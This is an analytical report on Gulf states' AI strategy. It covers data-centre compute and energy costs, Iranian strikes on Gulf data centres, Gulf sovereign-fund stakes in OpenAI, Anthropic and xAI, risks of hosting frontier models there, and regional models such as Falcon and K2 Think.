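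Measuring compute in megawatts also overstates China's share, because its own chips are less efficient. Europe 2031 gives China about 11 percent of the world's AI compute by power but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and Chinese production data, estimates that about 10 percent of the compute added since 2022 is in China and 72 percent is in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia draws 170 MW and has 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The first two halls in Abu Dhabi should therefore have three times Horinger's computing power, but less than a quarter of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2, owned by SpaceX, is the largest site in the world, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the size of the largest site doubling every seven months.

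Europe 2031 expects about 370 GW worldwide by 2031. If the whole Abu Dhabi campus and all of Humain's 6 GW were running by then, three years ahead of Humain's schedule, they would make up about 3 percent of that. This is roughly half the share forecast for Europe in the same paper, and below the 5–10 percent of new chips that Soliman thought the six Gulf states could take. It would still be a lot of compute for two countries with fewer than 50 million people combined.

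### Cheap power and expensive chips

Gulf officials usually start with energy when pitching to developers, and the region's electricity is cheap. Most of it comes from domestic gas that governments have traditionally sold to power stations below market prices. In October 2025 a Saudi solar project set the second-lowest price ever for solar power, 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Alexander estimates that the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant cost less than a third as much per megawatt as the newest American reactor.

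The desert heat offsets some of this advantage. Data centres in the Gulf use on average 1.8 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, against a world average of 1.54, so they need about 17 percent more power for the same work. Fresh water for cooling is also scarce. Better liquid cooling and building underground both help. These averages also include many older buildings, and a new AI data centre should be more efficient than those.

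Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost anyway. At illustrative prices of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Gulf and 8 cents in the United States, and with the average cooling efficiencies above, a gigawatt of computers running all year would cost about $790 million to power in the Gulf and $1.08 billion in the United States, a difference of roughly $290 million. Epoch AI's $37.9 billion for the facility, spread over five years, comes to $7.6 billion a year, so the saving on power equals about 4 percent of the annual capital cost. Humain's Riyadh tender implies about $10 billion per gigawatt for the building work, which suggests that most of the capital cost is chips and other hardware. Nvidia's prices therefore affect the cost of a Gulf data centre far more than gas prices do.

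Building quickly is worth more than cheap electricity. At $7.6 billion a year, two weeks with the chips installed but idle would cancel out the year's saving on power. Alexander argues that the Gulf can build quickly because state companies control generation and the grid, land is easy to get, and large energy projects take only a few years. There is also almost no local opposition, whereas campaigners in the United States have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars.

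That advantage is real but easy to overstate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that American projects still move faster than those in most other countries, even though grid limits, permits and political opposition slow them. If Stargate UAE's first halls open in December, they will have taken about 18 months from land clearing. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centres typically take less than two years, so Abu Dhabi is building at about the industry's normal pace.

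Power supply could become a problem once the campus is finished. It could then use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building a 5.2 GW solar plant with a 19 gigawatt-hour battery, mainly for data centres. The battery could run 1 GW of load for 19 hours, enough to get through a night, but the campus would need about five such projects or a good deal more gas and nuclear power. Abu Dhabi can probably afford this extra capacity, and it can decide to build it itself, unlike the chips.

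### Who will use it

When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the project would help more countries produce breakthroughs in areas such as medicine, education and energy. It was the first foreign site in OpenAI for Countries, a programme through which the company helps governments build their own AI infrastructure (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI stressed that it had worked "in close coordination with the U.S. government", according to ETCentric's *OpenAI-Led Stargate UAE Is Latest in Middle East Tech Push*. There were also commercial reasons for the project. OpenAI needed compute, Abu Dhabi had land, power and money, and Abu Dhabi's funds invest in OpenAI.

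The UAE has some demand of its own. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the best AI models. But the country has only about 11 million people, who are unlikely to use 1 GW of capacity, let alone 5 GW, so most of the customers will have to be abroad.

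The Commerce Department pointed out that nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, so American companies could serve them from there with little delay. A signal takes about a thirtieth of a second to travel that distance and back by optical cable. As Alexander notes, the time saved over a more distant site matters for live translation or guiding a vehicle. It matters much less for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer or an AI agent that works for an hour, and not at all for training, so location alone won't bring in most of the market.

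Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave Gulf governments a different reason to build. At the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024, he promoted sovereign AI, the idea that each country should own AI computing and models suited to it. He argued that a country's data contain its culture and history, and that it should produce its own intelligence from them. This is a good argument for some local capacity, especially for government records and Arabic. It also serves Nvidia's interests, because the company sells the chips that each country would need.

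Stargate UAE doesn't fit the idea well. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the campus's compute is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. UAE Preferred advertises "secure, sovereign and scalable compute to US companies", but it's unclear whose sovereignty that means. The chips that G42 keeps for its own cloud come closer to what Huang described.

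Huang resigned in November 2026. Soliman told Hancock that Nvidia's relationship with the Gulf is now institutional and rests on agreements between governments, though losing Huang "takes something off the table". Winter-Levy expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but announce fewer new deals. Both are probably right about the existing orders. The bigger loss may be Huang's ability to lobby in Washington and the Gulf at the same time, just when Humain needs new licences.

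Humain also needs money. The PIF has told its companies to rely less on state funds, so Humain is preparing to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029 and wants to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. Aramco's purchase of 49 percent of the company came with $2.6 billion in contributions for future investment. Those contributions, the November loans and the fund, if it reaches its target, would total about $5.8 billion. At Stargate UAE's cost per gigawatt, that would pay for roughly 150 MW, while 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion. Customers that bring their own chips would reduce Humain's share of the bill, but those customers would then own the most valuable part of the data centre.

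Humain is using investment to attract customers. Its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says its planned venture fund, which he wants to make larger than $10 billion, will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Luma AI, an American company in which Humain is a major investor, has already said it will run some of its models there. Such deals may fill some data halls early on, but they are weaker evidence of demand than a customer who comes without an investment, such as Amazon, which plans up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia by 2028.

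Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, has warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech real estate with no servers. Khazna, a developer with a commercial interest in appearing busy, says it has seen no slowdown in demand. But an adviser to data-centre operators in the region told Bloomberg that some foreign investors were carrying on as before while others were waiting to see what happens with the war.

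### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and within hours Iran began firing missiles and drones at all six Gulf states. On the second day a drone hit an Amazon data centre in the UAE, the first military attack on a large cloud company's facility, according to Alexander. By the end of March the attacks had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran said the data centres were legitimate targets because the US military used Amazon's systems for intelligence.

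Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. The strikes impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE, and banks and payment services went down. Separate zones protect well against fires and power cuts, but an attacker can hit several at once. Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Satellite images in July showed damage to two of its sites in Bahrain, and its services in the region were still disrupted in September.

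In a video in April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE by name and showed a map of its supposed site. Sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. The base presumably brings better air defences, but it also gives Iran another reason to target the area.

Reuters reported in September that the UAE was quietly redesigning the campus, most of which would become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering building some of them underground and putting the most sensitive, such as those with military data, inside mountains in the north and east. The plans also included drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection.

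The Straits Times carried G42's reply that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review to meet security standards. This doesn't really contradict the report, since such a review could produce these changes. Nobody has published what they would cost. Several smaller sites need more grid connections, guards and air defences than one large site. They would work well enough for running existing models but are less suited to training a very large one, because developers prefer to keep the chips for that close together.

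Alexander finished a first draft of his paper just before the war, then added a section on the war. He still thinks the Gulf will keep its advantages. Its sovereign wealth funds are far larger than any likely loss of revenue, its leaders remain committed to AI, and he had seen no domestic AI project cancelled. Cheap drones threaten data centres everywhere, so protection may become a normal cost of the business. Saudi Arabia could also build on its safer Red Sea coast, far from Iran, where it has already planned a 1.5 GW data centre at Neom.

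He is less sure about the public finances. In March he forecast large deficits for Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain, but thought the UAE might still run a surplus. Iranian strikes knocked out a fifth of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas, and repairs will take at least three years, so Qai's plans look more exposed than Abu Dhabi's. The war has also delayed new undersea internet cables, including Meta's 2Africa, which Gulf data centres need to serve customers on other continents.

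Alexander's argument about money and energy holds up well, at least for Abu Dhabi, but whether he is right about investor confidence depends on how the war ends. He expected investors to return quickly after a credible settlement, but thought repeated rounds of bombing could do lasting damage. In early September, Iran and the United States were exchanging strikes again.

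## What Gulf money buys and what Gulf laboratories build

Gulf governments need American permission to buy chips, but they have money, and companies that train frontier models need a lot of it. Since 2024, Gulf funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

### The stakes

MGX is the most active of these investors. It closed its first fund in July 2026 at $49 billion (Sergie, 2026, *Abu Dhabi’s ADGM now holds more than $100B in AI money*). The target had been $45 billion, and MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *斩获490亿美元！阿布扎比MGX打造史上最大AI基金之一，加码模型与算力投资*). This was the first time Abu Dhabi had relied on outside investors for such a fund (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Their money makes the fund bigger, but they expect a return, so MGX has less freedom to use the fund for Abu Dhabi's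 political aims.

The table lists MGX's investments and QIA's investments in Anthropic. Most of the MGX entries come from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), and the QIA entries come from Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

| Company | Date | Size of the whole round | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2024 | $6.6 billion | MGX |
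| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | MGX, as a co-leader |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $13 billion | QIA |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX, as a co-leader, and QIA |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $65 billion | MGX and QIA |
| xAI | January 2026 | $20 billion | MGX, QIA and Humain, which put in $3 billion |

Companies usually announce the size of a funding round but not what each investor paid, so the Gulf's exact holdings are mostly unknown, though probably small. Anthropic (2026) valued itself at $965 billion in the May round. A fund that bought a tenth of that round for $6.5 billion would have received about 0.7 percent of the company.

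More may follow. In November 2026 Gulf funds were reportedly discussing whether to join a new OpenAI round of $20–30 billion, according to Lee.

These sums are large for a fund but modest by the industry's standards. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips. At that rate they would spend the equivalent of MGX's entire fund in less than a month, and MGX's $10 billion a year is 1.5 percent of their budget. Gulf money matters more to OpenAI and Anthropic, which don't have a search engine or a cloud business to fund their spending.

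### What the shares are worth in influence

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its ownership unusually easy to see. Its seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, according to the *S-1* it filed for the listing. That vote elects three of the seven directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. A Gulf fund could therefore buy every ordinary share on the market and still not be able to elect a director.

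Much bigger investors are in the same position. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 percent, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk controls. The Gulf funds therefore have no obvious way to take control of any of the three companies.

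Amazon and Google's influence over Anthropic comes from renting it computers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner notes that contracts give such suppliers rights over financing, deliveries and unpaid rent that their shares don't, though he found no sign that any supplier had used these rights to pressure the company. If the same holds for the Gulf, hosting a laboratory's computers would give Abu Dhabi more influence than owning shares in it.

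Access is harder to judge. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes four agreements that OpenAI's Sam Altman signed on 2 November 2026, when he met Abu Dhabi's crown prince. Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to analyse investments. G42's subsidiary Inception42 will spend five years bringing the models to Emirati government offices, businesses and schools, and will build products with OpenAI for large organisations. Few countries with 11 million people get this much of Altman's time. But OpenAI sells its models to almost anyone, and Abu Dhabi might have got similar terms just by being a large customer and the host of Stargate UAE.

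Financial returns are the clearest benefit so far. Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion six months earlier, so MGX and QIA have made substantial paper gains.

### Amodei's memo

In 2024 Anthropic turned down Saudi investment on national security grounds, although an Emirati firm bought part of the Anthropic stake that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX had to sell. The company changed its policy in July 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a Slack message obtained by WIRED that it would seek money from the UAE and Qatar.

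Amodei's main reason for opening Anthropic to Gulf investment was competition. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he thought the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. Rivals were already taking the money. Amodei would have preferred an industry-wide refusal, and he described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gain by growing closer to Gulf governments. Because none of the others would hold back, he thought Anthropic was putting itself at a significant disadvantage by doing so alone.

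Anthropic's CEO wrote that the investment would enrich "dictators" and that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult rule for running a business, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

Amodei considered Gulf investment acceptable if it was "purely financial" and gave the investor no leverage, but he opposed large training clusters in the Middle East. He thought authoritarian governments could use a part of AI's supply chain for military dominance or to put pressure on democracies. He also recognized that an investor who may or may not join the next funding round has "some soft power", and he worried that the largest sums might come only with other concessions.

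QIA invested in Anthropic within two months. It was the first time the company had taken money from a Middle Eastern sovereign wealth fund, and it named QIA as a "significant" investor, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). MGX followed in February 2026, and both funds invested again in May.

Critics called this hypocrisy. Futurism covered the memo in *So Much for Ethical AI*, and the charge returned in 2026, when Anthropic published a policy paper arguing that democracies must lead in AI. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) contrasted that argument with the company's having an Emirati shareholder. The UAE bans political parties and free speech, and it scores 18 out of 100 in Freedom House's ratings of political rights and civil liberties. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah,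 told The Intercept that the investment made Anthropic's arguments look more like "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy. Anthropic declined to comment.

Amodei had already answered his critics in the memo, where he predicted a "Comms Headache" from commentators who did not understand the substance, presumably the difference between owning shares and hosting computers. He has a good case on control, since even The Intercept accepts that the UAE's stake and influence are probably small. But he has conceded the critics' main moral point, because the profits do go to the governments he calls dictatorships.

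The worry about soft power has also weakened since November. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale that went with it, more than Amodei's low-end figure for the whole Middle East. All seven buyers in the private sale were chip and cloud companies. A company that can sell shares to the public has less reason to fear that Abu Dhabi will skip the next round. OpenAI is more exposed to that risk because it is still raising money privately.

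### Frontier models in Gulf data centres

Writers on AI safety have worried more about Gulf data centres than about Gulf shareholders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made one of the fullest cases for this concern in *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA* in May 2025. He accepted that the unpublished terms might contain enough safeguards to justify the deals. But he did not consider the UAE and Saudi Arabia reliable allies, and he wanted arrangements that did not require Washington to trust them.

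The standard reply is that American companies will operate most of the machines. Winter-Levy partly agrees. In a report carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA, he says that the risks are more limited if American companies control and operate the data centres, but that Gulf companies with their own chips could use them for work such as autonomous weapons research. American operation would reduce some risks more than others.

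One risk is the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief can run the model without its maker's permission or safeguards. An American operator can encrypt the weights, vet its staff and watch for large transfers of data. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) defend the deals in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* and think the United States can deal with the security concerns. Mowshowitz agrees that good security is possible but does not know whether anyone will insist on it, and he thinks failure would be catastrophic.

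The host government has advantages that an ordinary thief lacks, because it controls the land, the police and the visas of everyone who works there. Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs both G42 and MGX, also runs Emirati intelligence, and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab has linked him to several hacking operations. This is already a practical question, because Abu Dhabi's government uses OpenAI models that run on chips inside the UAE, and the weights are presumably there too.

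An American operator gives even less protection against seizure. Its employees can't stop soldiers from entering the building, and as Mowshowitz points out, the host can cut the power at any time. The UAE is deterred from seizing the site because it would lose American chips, American investment and quite possibly American military protection in the middle of the war with Iran. The seized chips would still work for some years, though without replacements. Seizure therefore makes little sense for Abu Dhabi today, but it would become more tempting if one site held a large share of the world's compute or a model far ahead of everyone else's.

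Abu Dhabi's leverage over OpenAI also grows with its share of the company's computing. If OpenAI came to depend on Abu Dhabi for, say, a fifth of its computing, an Emirati request to loosen a model's rules on political speech would be difficult to refuse, even without a threat. American operators are no defence, because they would be under the same pressure. Spare capacity in other countries is a better one, and OpenAI should have plenty while the first phase of Stargate UAE amounts to about half a percent of world compute.

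American operators could do more about surveillance and repression, at least on their own machines, by refusing customers who would use them for it. But a government doesn't need a frontier cluster to watch its people. In 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was spying through ToTok, a messaging app that Citizen Lab's research tied to G42. An engineer who worked at G42 at the time later told Wired that AI had analysed all of the app's calls and messages for anything suspicious. G42's own chips would be more than enough for a modern version of this, even if American operators refused to help.

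The reply works well against misuse of the American-run machines, helps somewhat against theft, and does little about seizure or leverage. The Gulf's small current share of the world's compute is a better reason not to panic, but Gulf governments are spending money to increase it.

### Falcon, Jais, ALLaM and K2

Gulf laboratories have built their own AI models, and one of them, Falcon 180B, was among the strongest open models for a few months in 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon that spring and published the weights for anyone to download. Falcon 180B followed in September. TII trained it on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips.

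| Model | Developer | Release | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | G42, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras | August 2023 | 13 billion | Trained from scratch |
| Falcon 180B | TII | September 2023 | 180 billion | Trained from scratch |
| ALLaM | Saudi data authority, now Humain | 2024 | Up to 70 billion | Mostly Meta's Llama 2 |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | 32 billion | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 |
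| K2 Think V2 | MBZUAI | January 2026 | 70 billion | MBZUAI's own K2-V2 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi. Its K2 models are unrelated to Kimi K2, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot.

K2 Think got the most attention, because MBZUAI presented it as a small model that could match much larger ones at reasoning. MBZUAI reported a score of 81 percent on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a month after OpenAI reported almost 95 percent for GPT-5. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that K2 Think's training data contained some of the problems in its other tests. They also objected that MBZUAI had scored K2 Think on the best of three attempts at each problem but rivals on single attempts.

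Taken at face value, this was a good result for a model of its size, but Alibaba had done the hardest part of the work in China. Two years after G42 gave up Chinese hardware under American pressure, it launched a flagship model built on Alibaba's weights. K2 Think V2 removed that dependence by starting from a model that MBZUAI had trained itself. This is stronger evidence of independence than any benchmark score, although at 70 billion parameters the model is small by the standards of the leading laboratories.

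### Chips and people

Training compute explains part of the gap. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in 2025, about 130 times as much.

But the Gulf can now get more chips than its laboratories have ever used for a model. The 35,000 GB300s that Washington approved for G42 in November 2025 are equal to roughly 88,000 H100s. At 40 percent of their theoretical speed, they could repeat Falcon 180B's training in a little over a day and Grok 4's in about five and a half months. The Grok 4 run would be slow, and it would leave no chips for the experiments that come before a big training run or for paying customers. The Carnegie Endowment estimated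 in May 2025 that a Gulf company would need about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years to be on track for frontier-scale data centres. G42's approved chips came to less than a quarter of that, though it can buy more without a licence until April.

Recruiting researchers may be the harder problem. Frontier laboratories depend on people who have already trained several large models and know what goes wrong. Few such people exist, and most live around San Francisco, London or a few Chinese cities. Abu Dhabi can offer high salaries, no income tax and long-term visas, and it has recruited some senior people from abroad, including MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, who came from Carnegie Mellon University.

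Keeping researchers is harder than recruiting them. Some of the researchers who worked on Falcon later founded Adaptive ML, a start-up in Paris and New York. In May 2025 MBZUAI put two of the three laboratories of its new model institute in Paris and Silicon Valley. It makes sense to hire researchers where they want to live, but staff in California can change employers without moving house, taking their experience with them. Missile attacks on the UAE will probably make researchers less willing to move there.

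Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes Gulf companies as "far removed from the technological frontier" before the recent change of strategy. That slightly understates Falcon's standing in 2023 but is fair for the years since.

### Open models and the case for use

G42 relies partly on models that others share. "Frontier open models are essential," Peng Xiao said when the company joined an alliance started by Nvidia (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). G42 can add Arabic data to a strong open model, adapt it to local law and run it on its own machines, where no foreign company can switch it off. G42 also avoids the cost of training a model from scratch.

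Open models protect the UAE well against being cut off suddenly, but much less against slowly falling behind. Downloaded weights go out of date within a year or so, and G42 can't make Alibaba or an American laboratory release the next version.

Some people argue that countries gain more from using AI well than from training it. Microsoft, which sells AI in the UAE, estimated that 64 percent of the UAE's working-age people were using AI at the end of 2025, the highest share in the world and more than twice the American figure. Abu Dhabi's government has begun turning its regulations into a form that AI systems can check applications against, starting with food imports, though officials still make the decisions. If this works, the emirate will process permits faster than most governments, even if the model was trained elsewhere.

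A regional laboratory might lead the market for Arabic models. About 400 million people speak Arabic, in dialects that differ widely, and the internet has far less Arabic text than English. Jais and ALLaM responded to a real need in 2023 and 2024. The big American models have since become much better at Arabic, so a regional model now has to beat them at dialects, religious questions or local law to be worth choosing. G42 helped build Jais, but its subsidiary has just agreed to spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to Emirati schools and offices.
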